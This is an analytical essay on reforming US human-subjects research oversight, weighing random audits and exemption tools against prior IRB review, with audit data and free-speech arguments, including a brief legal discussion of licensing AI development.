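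In its letter, COGR also defended prior review as a real protection, but it objected to the data standards because it knew of no systemic problems or significant incidents involving breaches of confidentiality. There may have been few incidents because IRBs had prevented them, or because these studies were so safe that hardly anything would have gone wrong without an IRB. If the studies were that safe, losing prior review would do little harm. The absence of known incidents alone cannot settle which explanation is right, particularly when nobody had been auditing for them.

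Blum offered an alternative that anticipated later developments and may have influenced them. COGR wanted a panel of experts to widen and clarify the exempt categories, and it wanted researchers to use decision trees, "exemption wizards" and smart forms to find out whether their studies qualified. But the university would still oversee the screening and grant the exemption before the work began.

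### The federal advisory committee's objections

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP, 2011), which advises HHS, agreed that boards spent too long on minimal-risk work. But it explained that the job of confirming exemptions had gone to IRB offices because institutions were responsible for mistakes, IRBs understood the fine points of the rules, and researchers had a conflict of interest. Researchers also often underestimated the risks of their own studies, which even honest researchers can do.

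SACHRP argued that if HHS wanted researchers to make the decision, it should hold them directly responsible for it. Researchers would need regular training, and a panel of experts would have to rewrite the categories so that different researchers reached the same answer. The committee also objected to treating surveys as if leaks were the only danger. It gave the example of a study that interviews grieving relatives within days of a death, where encryption would not prevent the distress the interview itself could cause. The committee thought that such a study might well be appropriate, but that someone should consider its timing and questions first.

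SACHRP opposed compulsory audits, partly because HHS had not explained what standards the auditors would apply or what a university should do when it found a study in the wrong category. The committee also thought researchers might produce documents that nobody had previously needed, just to have something to show an auditor. It preferred universities to check classifications afterwards as a form of education and use the results to correct misunderstandings, without sanctions for people who had acted reasonably and in good faith.

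That last point fits the evidence from Brazil, where audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement. Punishing a sociologist who misread the criteria would achieve little. But the committee's scheme would also do little to stop a researcher who acts in bad faith, because it would make her responsible for her classification but let each university decide whether to check it.

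Later in the same letter, while discussing a proposed database of injuries and other problems, SACHRP remarked that nobody had found an accurate and meaningful way to measure how effective IRBs were. It suggested that random samples of research projects might be a more cost-effective way to find out. Although the committee rejected random audits as a duty for universities, it was willing to consider random sampling for measurement, which the arithmetic of small samples suggests is its best use.

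### The National Research Council's version

The plan's most substantial support came in 2014 from a National Research Council panel on the social and behavioural sciences. In its report, the panel strongly recommended adding an excused category to the Common Rule and specified several details that HHS had left open.

A researcher would register her study and start one week later. During that week, and only then, the IRB could read a small proportion of the new forms and redirect any study that belonged elsewhere. Each year a designated university office would audit another small proportion, chosen at random. Researchers would know when their studies were in the sample. If the auditor found a problem, the researcher would get time to fix it or send the study to an IRB.

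The panel also wanted a fuller form than HHS's one-page version. On its draft, the researcher describes the research question, the people involved, the tasks they will perform, how consent will be obtained, the risks, and the start and end dates. A researcher who collects identifiable information must also attach a plan for protecting it. The panel added this requirement because it thought HIPAA was a poor model, since HIPAA's rules exist to protect administrative health records, not survey data. The draft form also requires researchers to keep records of personnel and procedures, as laboratory notes or computer files, and to make them available for audit. HHS had proposed no such general requirement. With those records, an auditor could check what the researcher did as well as what she wrote on the form.

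The panel's one-week waiting period would not stop most misclassified studies from starting, because the IRB would read only a small share of the forms during that week. For the studies it does read, a week's delay is clearly better than a later audit, because the IRB can catch a mistake before anyone has taken part. But every researcher has to wait the week, including those whose forms nobody reads.

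The panel deliberately limited how many forms the IRB could read in that week. It feared that IRBs would end up screening excused research, as they had exempt research, unless the regulation itself restricted what they could do. When HHS introduced broad exemptions in 1981, it expected them to reduce IRBs' workload significantly, but it let institutions add whatever procedures they thought appropriate. Guidance that the government issued in 1995 and reaffirmed in 2002 strongly advised institutions not to let researchers decide for themselves that their work was exempt. Most institutions gave the decision to their IRBs, so studies that were meant to bypass the board still had to go to it for a ruling on whether they were exempt.

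The panel would excuse some studies that would make a cautious administrator hesitate, such as an anonymous survey of college students about their mental health history and a game in which a volunteer believes his computer partner is a person. Like HHS, the panel did not specify an audit rate. It went a little further on penalties, asking for federal guidance to explain the penalties for "flagrantly misclassifying" research, but it did not propose any. The guidance would separate careless researchers from dishonest ones, as SACHRP had also wanted.

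### From audits to a decision tool

HHS and the other Common Rule agencies published their formal proposal on 8 September 2015. By then they had abandoned the idea of having researchers classify and register their own studies, subject to a possible audit. They planned instead to build a web-based tool. A researcher would answer its questions, and it would determine whether her study was exempt. The agencies did not expect to let researchers decide without the tool, because researchers have a conflict of interest in judging their own studies.

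The university would have to keep a record of each exemption, with the study's name, the investigator's name and the category. Saving the tool's output would be enough. The agencies did not propose audits, although they asked the public whether audits were necessary.

The 2015 proposal therefore dealt with a narrower problem than the 2011 plan, at least in principle. Software applies the same criteria to everybody, so it can correct a researcher who misreads the rules or, impatient to start, bends them a little in her own favour. But correcting a false description of the study requires somebody to compare the researcher's answers with the actual work. The 2015 proposal did not include this check, and the audits planned in 2011 would seldom have made it either.

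The agencies received about 280 comments on the tool, roughly half in favour and half against, according to their *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the Federal Register. They had not yet built the tool, and a large majority of commenters complained that they could not judge it properly without seeing it. Some supporters described long waits for exemption decisions. Some opponents expected researchers to "game the system" with misleading answers. Others replied that researchers could already do this in an IRB application, and that good software might check some of the answers. Several commenters doubted that their universities would allow the tool, at least until it had proved itself, and some did not believe that its decision would protect anyone from a lawsuit.

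One large academic organisation objected that researchers are often confused about the exempt categories and learn how the rules apply to their projects by talking to IRB staff. A researcher who gets an answer from a questionnaire misses that conversation. This is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the weeks that other researchers spend waiting for a conversation they do not need.

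The final rule, published on 19 January 2017, left the tool out. The agencies accepted that people had found it hard to comment on a tool that did not exist. They still believed that a well-designed and tested tool could be a quick way to decide on exemptions, so they promised to keep exploring the idea and to consult the public separately if they ever developed one. They also dropped the requirement to keep a record of each exemption. The Federal Register notice presents this as preserving flexibility in how institutions make the decision. As a result, federal rules do not guarantee that auditors would have a list of exempt studies to sample from.

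HHS lists the proposed data safeguards, along with the exemption tool, among the 2015 proposals that the final rule did not adopt. In 2011 those safeguards had been the main reason for thinking that a survey with names attached could do without an IRB. The agencies instead required a limited IRB review of privacy for surveys like the sociologist's. A board member now reads her storage plan, although HHS had doubted that boards were qualified to review such plans.

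### The exemption pilot

While people were complaining that they could not see a decision tool, several universities were already testing one. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which 10 federal agencies and 154 research institutions work together to reduce paperwork, ran a pilot from 2014 to 2017, which ended too late to settle the argument over the rule. The fullest account here is the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, which is optimistic about the tool and was written by people who helped to revise it.

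The "wizard" was an online questionnaire that closely followed the federal government's flowcharts for deciding whether a study is exempt. Ten universities volunteered and supplied 542 cases. Investigators ran each case through the wizard, which took less than 15 minutes on average. The test checked whether the wizard's determination agreed with the one the university's IRB made separately.

The wizard did not give a final answer in most cases. It set aside roughly 30% because they involved children, prisoners or other potentially vulnerable people, because the researcher had some other power over the subjects (as a teacher has over students), or because of other concerns that might need a closer look. It flagged another 120 because the answers contained anomalies, which suggested that investigators had trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". It gave a final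 answer in the remaining 264 cases, and that answer matched the IRB's in 81% of them.

| Outcome | Cases (approximate) | Share of all 542 |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside for closer review | 158 | 29% |
| Flagged for anomalous answers | 120 | 22% |
| Fully processed, agreed with the IRB | 214 | 39% |
| Fully processed, disagreed with the IRB | 50 | 9% |

The 81% therefore applies only to the easier half of the cases. A tool that passes difficult studies to a person is safer than one that always produces an answer. But it saves less time than readers might expect from the 81%, since only about two in five of all cases got an automatic decision that matched the board's.

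The Association for Psychological Science article argues that the true rate of agreement may have been higher. A review of the cases found at least 10 in which the university applied stricter criteria than federal rules require, and up to 23 in which the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. If all 33 count as agreements, the total rises from about 214 to 247 of the 264, or 94%.

It seems fair to credit the wizard with the 10 cases in which it disagreed with a board that was stricter than the law. Crediting it with the misunderstandings seems less fair, because the tool is meant to let investigators reach the right answer on their own. If they misunderstand its questions, the tool has failed, whoever is to blame. Adding only the 10 cases would bring the figure to about 85%.

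Wrongly exempting a study is a more serious error than sending an exempt study to the IRB, because the subjects lose a protection and probably nobody notices, whereas an unnecessary review only takes some of the researcher's time. The article does not divide the disagreements by type of error, but the most important weakness it identifies in the wizard was a matter of wrong exemptions. The wizard did not screen well enough for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug abuse, when the researcher was also collecting data that might identify people.

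The roughly 17 disagreements left after both adjustments are still about 6% of the processed cases. If all of them were wrong exemptions, a register of 2,000 studies with the same error rate would contain about 130 misclassified studies, more than twice the 60 assumed in the earlier example.

#### Agreement and correctness

The pilot judged the wizard only against the IRB's decision, which is not a very reliable standard. HHS noted in 2011 that different IRBs sometimes required different levels of review for the same study. When two boards disagree about a study, the same wizard result can count as correct at one and as an error at the other. In the 10 cases with stricter local rules, the board disagreed with the wizard, but the wizard may have been right.

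The wizard and the board can also make the same mistake, because both depend on what the investigator tells them. If she leaves the sleeping pill out of both accounts, both will find her study exempt. The pilot also wasn't a severe test of honesty. An IRB was going to make its own determination of every study, so an investigator presumably had little to gain by giving the wizard misleading answers. She would have more to gain if the wizard's answer let her start the study that afternoon.

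The overall rate of agreement also does not show how well the wizard distinguished exempt studies from those that needed review. Suppose, for illustration, that the boards considered 81% of the 264 studies exempt. Labeling every study exempt would then have matched their judgments as often as the wizard did. Measuring the wizard's performance would require the number of studies that the boards judged exempt and the number of those that the wizard got right, along with the same two numbers for the studies that needed review.

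The pilot shows that software can reproduce a large share of the routine decisions IRB offices make. It provides no evidence on whether those decisions prevent harm, because neither the wizard nor the IRB checked what happened to the subjects.

#### The revised wizard

After the pilot, the developers made the wizard more cautious. They put the questions that rule out a study first, so that an investigator with an unsuitable project would find out quickly (in less than four minutes in one demonstration). They restricted the wizard to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data, and rewrote its explanations of "research" and "human subjects". They also added questions about sensitive topics, so a study that collects identifiers along with information on drug and alcohol use, sexual behaviour, mental illness, crime, immigration status or personal finances now goes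 to an IRB.

The nurse survey shows how hard it is to write such a list. The sociologist keeps email addresses and asks about mistakes at work. A nurse could lose her job if her answers leaked, but the developers don't name mistakes at work as a topic. Unless another question flags the survey, it might pass as exempt when the Common Rule requires at least a limited review. The developers could add workplace errors to the list, but someone could then think of another study whose risks it misses.

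The revised wizard records the studies that investigators review themselves, so that an IRB can monitor them later. A university could draw a random sample from this record, which is fairly close to the register HHS had in mind in 2011. At the time of the article, the developers had begun another comparison between the new version and human reviewers.

### Who decides now

The Common Rule still does not specify who must decide whether a study is exempt. In guidance that predates the 2017 revision, OHRP, the HHS office that oversees the protection of research subjects, tells institutions to identify clearly, by name, role or position, who is responsible for the decision. HHS has the final say on whether research it conducts or supports is exempt. The earlier advice against letting researchers decide alone was not binding. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019)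 reported that the revised rule also leaves institutions some room for interpretation.

Universities have used that flexibility differently. The University of Oregon's tool helps a researcher check whether her project is likely to qualify as exempt and fill in the right application, but the university's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* say she may not begin until the compliance office has confirmed the exemption in writing. Iowa State University's wizard determines exempt status itself, but it is open only to research teams made up of university employees and students, with no conflicts of interest related to the study. *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024), the university's guidance, warns that the result will be correct only if every answer is accurate.

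Universities have even more freedom with research that has no federal funding. Many used to promise the government, by ticking a box on a form, that they would apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever paid for it. HHS removed that option when it revised the rule, and it expected some universities to then try more flexible ways of overseeing low-risk studies. If state law allowed it, a university could therefore test the 2011 plan on its own surveys without federal funding, letting researchers register their studies and start immediately, and auditing a random sample. It would have to decide what HHS had left open, including how many studies to audit and what to do about a researcher who had chosen the wrong category.

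## The case IRB critics make against review before the start

Eight months after HHS published its plan, Columbia University psychiatrists Klitzman and Appelbaum urged it to go further. In *To Protect Human Subjects, Review What Was Done, Not Proposed* (2012), they argued that auditing a sample of studies could gradually replace prior review for much research on people. Other critics have criticized IRBs more harshly, but the best-known propose remedies other than audits, such as lawsuits, advisory boards or a return to an earlier kind of IRB.

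### What a board can know beforehand

Klitzman and Appelbaum point out that a board sees only what researchers say they will do. It therefore spends most of its time on the details of plans and consent forms, and researchers learn to polish those documents instead of improving how they treat their subjects. The sociologist might spend a week rewording her consent text to satisfy a board, and neither she nor the board would find out whether the nurses understood it.

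Boards also have to guess whether a phrase will confuse people, whether a question will upset them, and whether a payment is so large that it will tempt people into a study against their better judgment. Ethicists disagree widely about how much money is too much, and boards disagree about how risky even common procedures are. Members get little chance to improve their guesses, because researchers generally don't have to report how well the consent process worked or how subjects reacted.

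Finally, boards reviewing the same study often reach different decisions and rewrite the same consent form in different ways. IRBs usually defend these differences as a reflection of local values, but Klitzman and Appelbaum think they often reflect personalities and institutional habits, and note that a single board's decisions can vary over time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a review of 52 studies that found wide variation in boards' judgments, even on identical plans.

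Disagreement between boards is weaker evidence against prior review than the critics suggest. If two boards disagree, at least one has probably misjudged the study, but either may still have spotted a real danger. Auditors would disagree too, and Klitzman and Appelbaum concede that many of these problems could arise in any system, though they argue that speculation makes them worse. That is plausible for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether subjects understood a form, but less so for questions of values, such as how large a payment is fair, which an auditor will find as hard as the board did.

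### What an audit could measure

Klitzman and Appelbaum wanted auditors to go beyond the registration form and use validated questionnaires to measure how well subjects understood a study and whether its procedures distressed them. An auditor might ask 40 of the nurses what they thought would happen to their answers. If 25 believed the survey was anonymous, the consent text failed, however carefully a board had edited it. A researcher who expects this test has a reason to try a shorter text or a phone call, and others can copy whatever works.

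Some evidence suggests that boards would learn something from such tests. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing *From Oversight to Overkill* by the physician and lawyer Simon Whitney, describes an experiment by Lasagna and Epstein. They gave people one of three consent forms for a hypothetical procedure and then quizzed them. Those who read a short form listing only the major risks scored twice as high as those who read the longest one. A board that keeps adding warnings may therefore leave subjects less well informed.

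But an audit can only detect distress after a study has caused it. In the advisory committee's example of interviews with grieving relatives, a board could ask the researcher to wait a month, while an auditor could only report that the relatives had found the interview painful. That may be acceptable for a mildly upsetting questionnaire, since the distress soon passes and the audit's findings may spare many later subjects, but not for a study that could injure someone. Klitzman and Appelbaum accept that prior review may be desirable for studies with substantial risks and uncertain benefits, which would require someone to identify those studies before they start.

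Questionnaires also miss harms that subjects don't know about. A nurse who can report that a question upset her may not know that a stranger has copied the file of subjects' addresses.

### Sanctions, appeals and riskier studies

Klitzman and Appelbaum suggested closer monitoring for a researcher who fails an audit, and perhaps prior review of her future studies. This would protect her next subjects and cost the university little, but it is a rather mild deterrent. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain, so a researcher who skipped one review would have to face more than 20 later ones. A busy laboratory might need that many reviews, but a doctoral student running her only study would lose nothing.

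The two psychiatrists also wanted the federal office that oversees IRBs to set up regional appeal boards. An IRB loses nothing by quibbling over a plan, and a researcher who objects can usually complain only to the board that made the decision. Appeal boards could exist under prior review, but a researcher waiting to start has a strong incentive to give in, because an appeal means further delay. When a study is audited, it is already under way or finished, so both sides can argue from evidence of what happened.

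Klitzman and Appelbaum would extend retrospective review step by step to riskier studies if it worked for minimal-risk research, with more ethics training for researchers. They call for careful assessment of the changes but do not say what results would justify the next step. Good results from surveys would be weak evidence about drug trials. Even 300 survey audits that found no faults would be compatible with a fault rate of 1%, which may be tolerable for confusing forms but not for fatal doses in a drug trial.

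Some institutions already audit studies that their IRBs have approved. Klitzman and Appelbaum reject this combination as a general solution because it adds costs while keeping the delays and the emphasis on paperwork. Their case for replacing prior review therefore holds only if prior review prevents little harm in low-risk research, or at least less than audits would.

### Tax audits, Medicare and lawsuits

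Klitzman and Appelbaum say that society often checks people afterwards. Their examples are tax audits, audits of Medicare (the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans), hospital accreditation, the boards that monitor safety during clinical trials, and lawsuits. They admit that none of these is exactly comparable to protecting research subjects.

In fiscal 2011, the Internal Revenue Service examined 1.1% of more than 140 million individual returns and recouped over $55 billion, while enforcement cost about $5.5 billion. The total probably includes other enforcement, such as collecting overdue tax, since it would otherwise come to some $36,000 per audited return. A university's audits of research will not pay for themselves. A tax authority that finds a false return two years late can still collect the money plus interest, as can Medicare when it discovers an overpayment,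 but a university that finds a leaked file two years late cannot make the nurses' answers private again.

The monitoring boards are a closer match because they look at what is happening to patients. But they do so while the trial is running, and they can recommend stopping it. They also follow a whole trial rather than sampling a few trials, and the trial normally has IRB approval already. They are a good argument for checking research in progress, but they don't show that checking can replace prior approval.

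A lawsuit requires someone who knows they were harmed, can prove who did it and is willing to sue. Much of what Klitzman and Appelbaum want to measure is also not grounds for a lawsuit. Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, points out that carelessly causing someone mental distress does not ordinarily create liability unless there is a physical injury or an unusually personal relationship. A nurse who was miserable for an evening after answering the survey would probably not win damages.

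### Critics who would rely on punishment

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants to abolish IRBs. When Inside Higher Ed interviewed him about his book *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he said society should regulate researchers as it regulates most people, by punishing wrongdoers through administrative penalties, criminal prosecutions or private lawsuits. If existing penalties are too weak, it can add harsher ones. He compares researchers with doctors and journalists, who don't need a board's permission for each treatment or interview question, even though doctors' misjudgments injure far more people each year than research ever has and journalists invade people's privacy every day.

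The comparison with doctors leaves out that a doctor needs a licence before treating anyone and treats patients for their own benefit, while research may expose people to risks for the benefit of others. Schneider also proposes no audits, so the chance of punishment would depend mostly on complaints. In *Research Censorship on Campus* (2015), a review of Schneider's book, Annas notes that Schneider gives no blueprint for reform because reform was not his goal. Annas would keep IRBs but give members of the public a majority of the seats, open the meetings and let a national agency hear appeals.

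The historian Zachary Schrag draws a similar contrast in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do institutional review boards stifle free speech?* (2007). He writes that the IRB system rejects relying on lawsuits to deter bad behaviour and instead adopts the idea that "all is forbidden unless it is specifically approved". The passage compares two ways of regulating speech and doesn't include a plan for auditing research.

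Hamburger, also a law professor, would have the government weigh the risks when it decides which research to fund and when it lets researchers into prisons, military bases and other places it controls. Otherwise he would rely mainly on liability after the event, with a stricter duty for doctors who study their own patients. He admits that this will not prevent every injury.

Hamburger also sees a difficulty in replacing boards with lawsuits, because the threat of lawsuits has helped to spread prior review. Once IRB approval became the standard precaution, universities began to fear that a court would treat a study without it as careless, so many sent even research without federal funding to their boards. A university that switched to audits would have the same worry. Hamburger suggests that courts could limit a university's liability for what professors do in their independent research.

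### Critics who would change the boards

In *Is mandatory research ethics reviewing ethical?* (2013), Dyck and Allen propose making most boards advisory. Researchers would assess their own risks, ask colleagues for advice and take responsibility for what they did, under a professional code like those of the health professions. For any study with more than negligible risk, they would file a public account of how they planned to protect their subjects. Prior review might remain compulsory for some vulnerable groups, such as prisoners, refugees and people unable to consent, and for work meant to expose illegal behaviour.

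The public filing resembles registration, but Dyck and Allen do not propose auditing it. As under most professional codes, colleagues would presume that a researcher was behaving well until someone made an allegation and presented evidence. Journalists or subjects could compare the filing with what happened, though they would rarely be able to see the log.

Some of their best evidence concerns repeated review. In one project, eight supplementary reviews of a study that the researchers' own IRB had already approved cost about $56,000. Together, the nine reviews involved 15,000 pages of documents and, according to the researchers, had no discernible effect on the protection of subjects. This is a strong argument against the later reviews, but it doesn't show that the first was useless. The NIH has since dealt with part of the problem by requiring, from 2018, a single IRB for the multi-site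 studies it funds.

Whitney, who once served on Stanford's IRB, wants to return to the system as it was before 1998. According to Astral Codex Ten, he would allow research without risk to proceed on verbal or minimal written consent and remove trivial warnings from consent forms. Institutions would run their boards with little federal interference, and researchers could appeal to a dean or chancellor. He does not propose audits, and inspections are part of his account of what went wrong.

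Between 1998 and 2002, after several deaths in trials, HHS suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities. The Institute for Progress says inspectors in this period focused largely on small procedural lapses. According to Whitney, Duke University's offences included failing to document properly whether enough board members had attended each meeting. Universities responded by hiring compliance staff, and Northwestern's IRB office grew from two people to 45 by 2007. Paperwork checks backed by very heavy penalties had made prior review slower and more defensive. Audits of researchers could have the same effect if auditors could shut down a laboratory over a badly kept file.

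In one of Whitney's cases, federal officials also intervened after a study had started. Nurses in Michigan intensive care units were reminding doctors to follow a safety checklist. An IRB had cleared the project, but the officials read about it in the *New Yorker*, disagreed with the board and stopped the study. They demanded consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, although most of the patients were unconscious. They relented after public criticism. Astral Codex Ten credits the project with saving about 1,500 lives over the course of the study, but nobody knows how many people died because of the six-month interruption.

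The critics' best-known estimate of the harm from delay is based on ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. British doctors could use their judgment about how to ask for consent. In the United States, an IRB required a four-page form, which patients had to read and sign during a heart attack, and recruitment was about a hundred times slower relative to population. Whitney and Schneider estimated that an eight-month delay in getting approval would have caused between 3,600 and 20,500 deaths, depending on how quickly doctors learned of the results and changed their practice. Even the low figure far exceeds the handful of research deaths that Whitney could find in the past 25 years. But ISIS-2 tested drugs on seriously ill people, and Klitzman and Appelbaum would at first have audited only minimal-risk research, so the trial's delay is a better argument for shorter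 forms and quicker boards than for auditing surveys.

Recent reformers have also tended to keep prior review. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, propose ten principles to make boards more transparent and limit their efforts to remove every risk. The Institute for Progress would let researchers choose among accredited IRBs, so that boards would have to compete. Although competition would probably make boards faster, it might not make them better at protecting people, since researchers can easily see how long a board takes but not how much harm it prevents.

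### Whether few injuries show that review works

Dyck and Allen observe that there have been very few serious abuses since prior review became compulsory, and that boards rarely stop unethical research because researchers rarely submit any. A defender of IRBs can read this as success, because researchers who know a board will read their plans may drop a dangerous idea or add a safeguard before they apply, and the board's records won't show the change. Dyck and Allen think it more likely that most researchers are conscientious anyway, and that the few who aren't avoid the board or mislead it.

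Supporters of audits can't easily dismiss this defense of prior review, because they also expect people to behave better when they know someone may check. It is an empirical question whether a guaranteed review of the plan or a small chance of an audit affects a researcher's conduct more, and Olken's road experiment did not compare the two.

The available figures don't settle whether prior review prevents much harm. Hamburger cites a survey of 2,384 research projects in the mid-1970s, 3% of which reportedly harmed subjects. They harmed 158 people in total, mostly in trivial or temporary ways. But many funded projects already needed committee approval by then, so the survey doesn't show how much harm research would have done without review. In a 1979 survey, a quarter of IRB chairs said that they had refused permission for a survey because its questions were sensitive. Fewer than 2% of the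 sociology and IRB chairs who replied knew of a question that had harmed anyone. The boards may have blocked harmless surveys, or there may have been so little harm because they blocked the harmful ones.

Boards can fail. An ethics committee reviewed the Willowbrook study, in which researchers deliberately infected institutionalized children with hepatitis, and the Tuskegee study was apparently reviewed too. IRBs also approved the trials in which Jesse Gelsinger and Ellen Roche died around 2000. Approval therefore does not guarantee safety, though we cannot tell from these cases how many other deaths boards have prevented.

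In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that the two agencies overseeing IRBs had not assessed how effective the boards were. The University of Pennsylvania, which hosts a research group on the question, says effectiveness is hard to assess partly because it is easier to document a harm than to show that a board prevented one. The methods the Government Accountability Office suggested included sending boards mock research plans and surveying research subjects.

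Hamburger wrote in 2004 that only a large controlled experiment could measure what IRBs achieve, and that nobody could run one now that the boards were compulsory. Such an experiment is possible for exempt research, because federal rules do not require a board to review most of it. In *Reforming the IRB in Experimental Fashion* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar described a design for one at the University of Chicago. The university would randomly assign researchers either to ordinary IRB review or to a web tool that would exempt low-risk studies within minutes. It would then compare delays, costs, complaints, data breaches, misconduct and harm to subjects. The experiment had not begun when he wrote.

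Comparing self-exempted low-risk studies with reviewed ones would be a fair test of whether prior review prevents common problems, but an effect on rare problems would be harder to detect. Suppose IRB review prevents one serious injury in every 1,000 low-risk studies. With 1,000 studies in each group, a university would expect one injury among the self-exempted studies and none among the reviewed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also require looking equally hard for harm in both groups, and random audits would be a sensible way to do that.

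*In defence of governance* (Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan, 2018) defends oversight without relying on a count of injuries. It argues that organised research is part of human flourishing, so society has a legitimate interest in how researchers conduct it. Hammersley, in *Response to Sheehan et al's 'In defence of governance'*, replies that the paper misrepresents some of the main criticisms of compulsory review and does not answer them effectively. Even if Sheehan and colleagues are right, a public interest in research could justify audits as well as prior approval. Choosing between them still requires some idea of what each prevents and what burdens it imposes.

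### The constitutional objection

Hamburger's main argument is that IRBs license speech, for example by requiring sociologists to get approval before they put questions to adults. This objection would apply even if IRBs prevented a good deal of harm. Licensing is a form of prior restraint, which is an official order or rule that stops someone from speaking or publishing before they do it. American courts are much more suspicious of prior restraint than of punishment afterwards. Hamburger objects to licensing in particular because everyone must ask permission, including the many people whose speech would harm nobody. He compares IRBs with the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England, which the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press was meant to rule out.

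Hamburger (2007), *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?*, replies to a fellow law professor, Richard Epstein, who had argued roughly that IRBs regulate conduct and that universities accept the rules in exchange for grants. Federal rules define research as systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge, and Hamburger thinks this amounts to regulating attempts to form and publish ideas. He adds that negligence law also puts pressure on research that receives no federal money.

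The free speech argument is much stronger for interviews than for injections, because drugs can be regulated without regulating speech. Other scholars accept only part of it. Annas finds it hard to see IRBs as government agencies, because universities appoint their members, and he prefers to object on grounds of academic freedom. Chen, a legal scholar in Taiwan, agrees that the present rule is a prior restraint but would fix it by narrowing the boards' discretion. In the podcast *Silencing Scholarship* (2025), lawyers from NCLA, a civil liberties group, discuss a doctoral student's lawsuit against the University of Tennessee's IRB, which had barred the student from interviewing people about the abuse of domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates.

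Retrospective audit largely avoids this objection because the researcher doesn't need permission to speak. Reason's *Academia's Unconstitutional Restraining Order* argues that a government check on what a scholar had read in a library would be a serious restriction, but minor compared with having to get approval for the visit.

#### Rules on AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the same body of law to artificial intelligence. They support restricting dangerous AI and want the restrictions to survive in court. One policy they examine would let the government classify AI research findings as secret, as it does with some nuclear research. The other would require developers to get approval before training or releasing powerful models.

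Mark and Scher say that classifying findings would be a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 2025 they doubted that predictions about future AI systems would meet that test without hard evidence.

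They expect licensing of models to fare better. They treat it as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts may accept if the licensing body has clear standards and decides promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Many IRBs would do badly if judged by these conditions. Dyck and Allen cite a delay of up to 445 days, and Klitzman and Appelbaum complain that researchers can usually appeal only to the board that ruled against them.

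Hamburger is more hostile to licensing. He argues that the Supreme Court has been reluctant to uphold licences for written and spoken words, as opposed to conduct or the use of public property. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on what the licence covers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software. A federal court agreed that his code was speech, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

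Hamburger allows that the government can perhaps license especially harmful physical conduct, as long as it does not single out researchers. An experiment in which an AI system acts on a computer network looks more like conduct than a paper about the experiment does. Requiring approval before running such a system might therefore be easier to defend if the rule applied to anyone who ran one, whether for research or for profit.

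Courts strongly prefer punishment afterwards to restraint beforehand, but they make exceptions when punishment would come too late. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject.

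## Audits of medical research: what they found and changed

Auditors have been checking medical research in the United States since the 1970s, so there are figures on how often they find broken rules. Most of these audits concern hospital patients and drug trials, and in nearly every case an IRB had approved the study before the audit.

### A cancer network's audits of its own members

The National Cancer Institute pays for a large system of clinical trials run by about a dozen networks of hospitals. One network, the Cancer and Leukemia Group B, audited every member institution in repeated rounds, rather than a random sample of them. In these networks the auditors are doctors and research staff from the member institutions. They compare the trial's records with the hospital's own for a sample of patients, check for signed consent forms and IRB oversight, and grade each deviation as minor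 or major. The institute gets a written report.

The network completed three rounds of audits in about nine years, making 459 visits that covered more than 2,300 patients, or about five per visit. The auditors found two cases of scientific impropriety, which is 0.4% of visits (95% confidence interval about 0.05% to 1.6%). The rate per institution is roughly three times as high because the auditors visited each one about three times.

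This kind of audit is harder to cheat than a second reading of a registration form, because nurses and laboratories write much of a hospital record for their own purposes. An auditor can catch an invented test result by checking the record. This gives auditors a partly independent check on researchers, much as employers' reports give the Danish tax authority a check on taxpayers. But the auditors were colleagues of the people they audited, which may have made them lenient.

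The network considered the improvement that followed its audits more worthwhile than catching two offenders. But it had no unaudited hospitals for comparison, and its members may have improved simply because they had run more trials.

### Consent forms in veterans' hospitals

The largest set of figures comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. In *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, Tsan and Puglisi (2023) analysed audits at the VA's 107 research facilities from 2010 to 2021. Compliance officers at each facility had to check every consent form each year and every study every three years, using the department's checklists. The audits did not use random sampling, and researchers could roughly predict when the officer would come.

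From 2012 to 2021 the officers examined about 809,000 consent forms and found that 1,050 (0.13%) were missing or unsigned. They also checked for the separate permission that patients must give under HIPAA, the health privacy law, before researchers use their records. In more than 43,000 study audits, they found only four studies that had gone ahead without the required IRB approval, all before 2013.

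| Fault or event | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent missing or unsigned (share of forms) | no data | 0.36% | 0.11% | 0.03% | 0.39% |
| Privacy permission missing (share of those required) | no data | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.56% | 1.43% |
| Serious, unexpected, research-related events (per 100 studies) | 1.19 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Tsan and Puglisi conclude that the department's protections appeared effective and that none of their five measures got worse. Whether the measures got worse depends on the years compared. Missing consent was about as common in 2021 as in 2012, but 13 times as common as in 2016. Tsan's later analysis, which found that consent had deteriorated, began in 2016, the best year in this series. The serious events fell by 70% between 2010 and 2021, but twice rose back above one per 100 studies in between.

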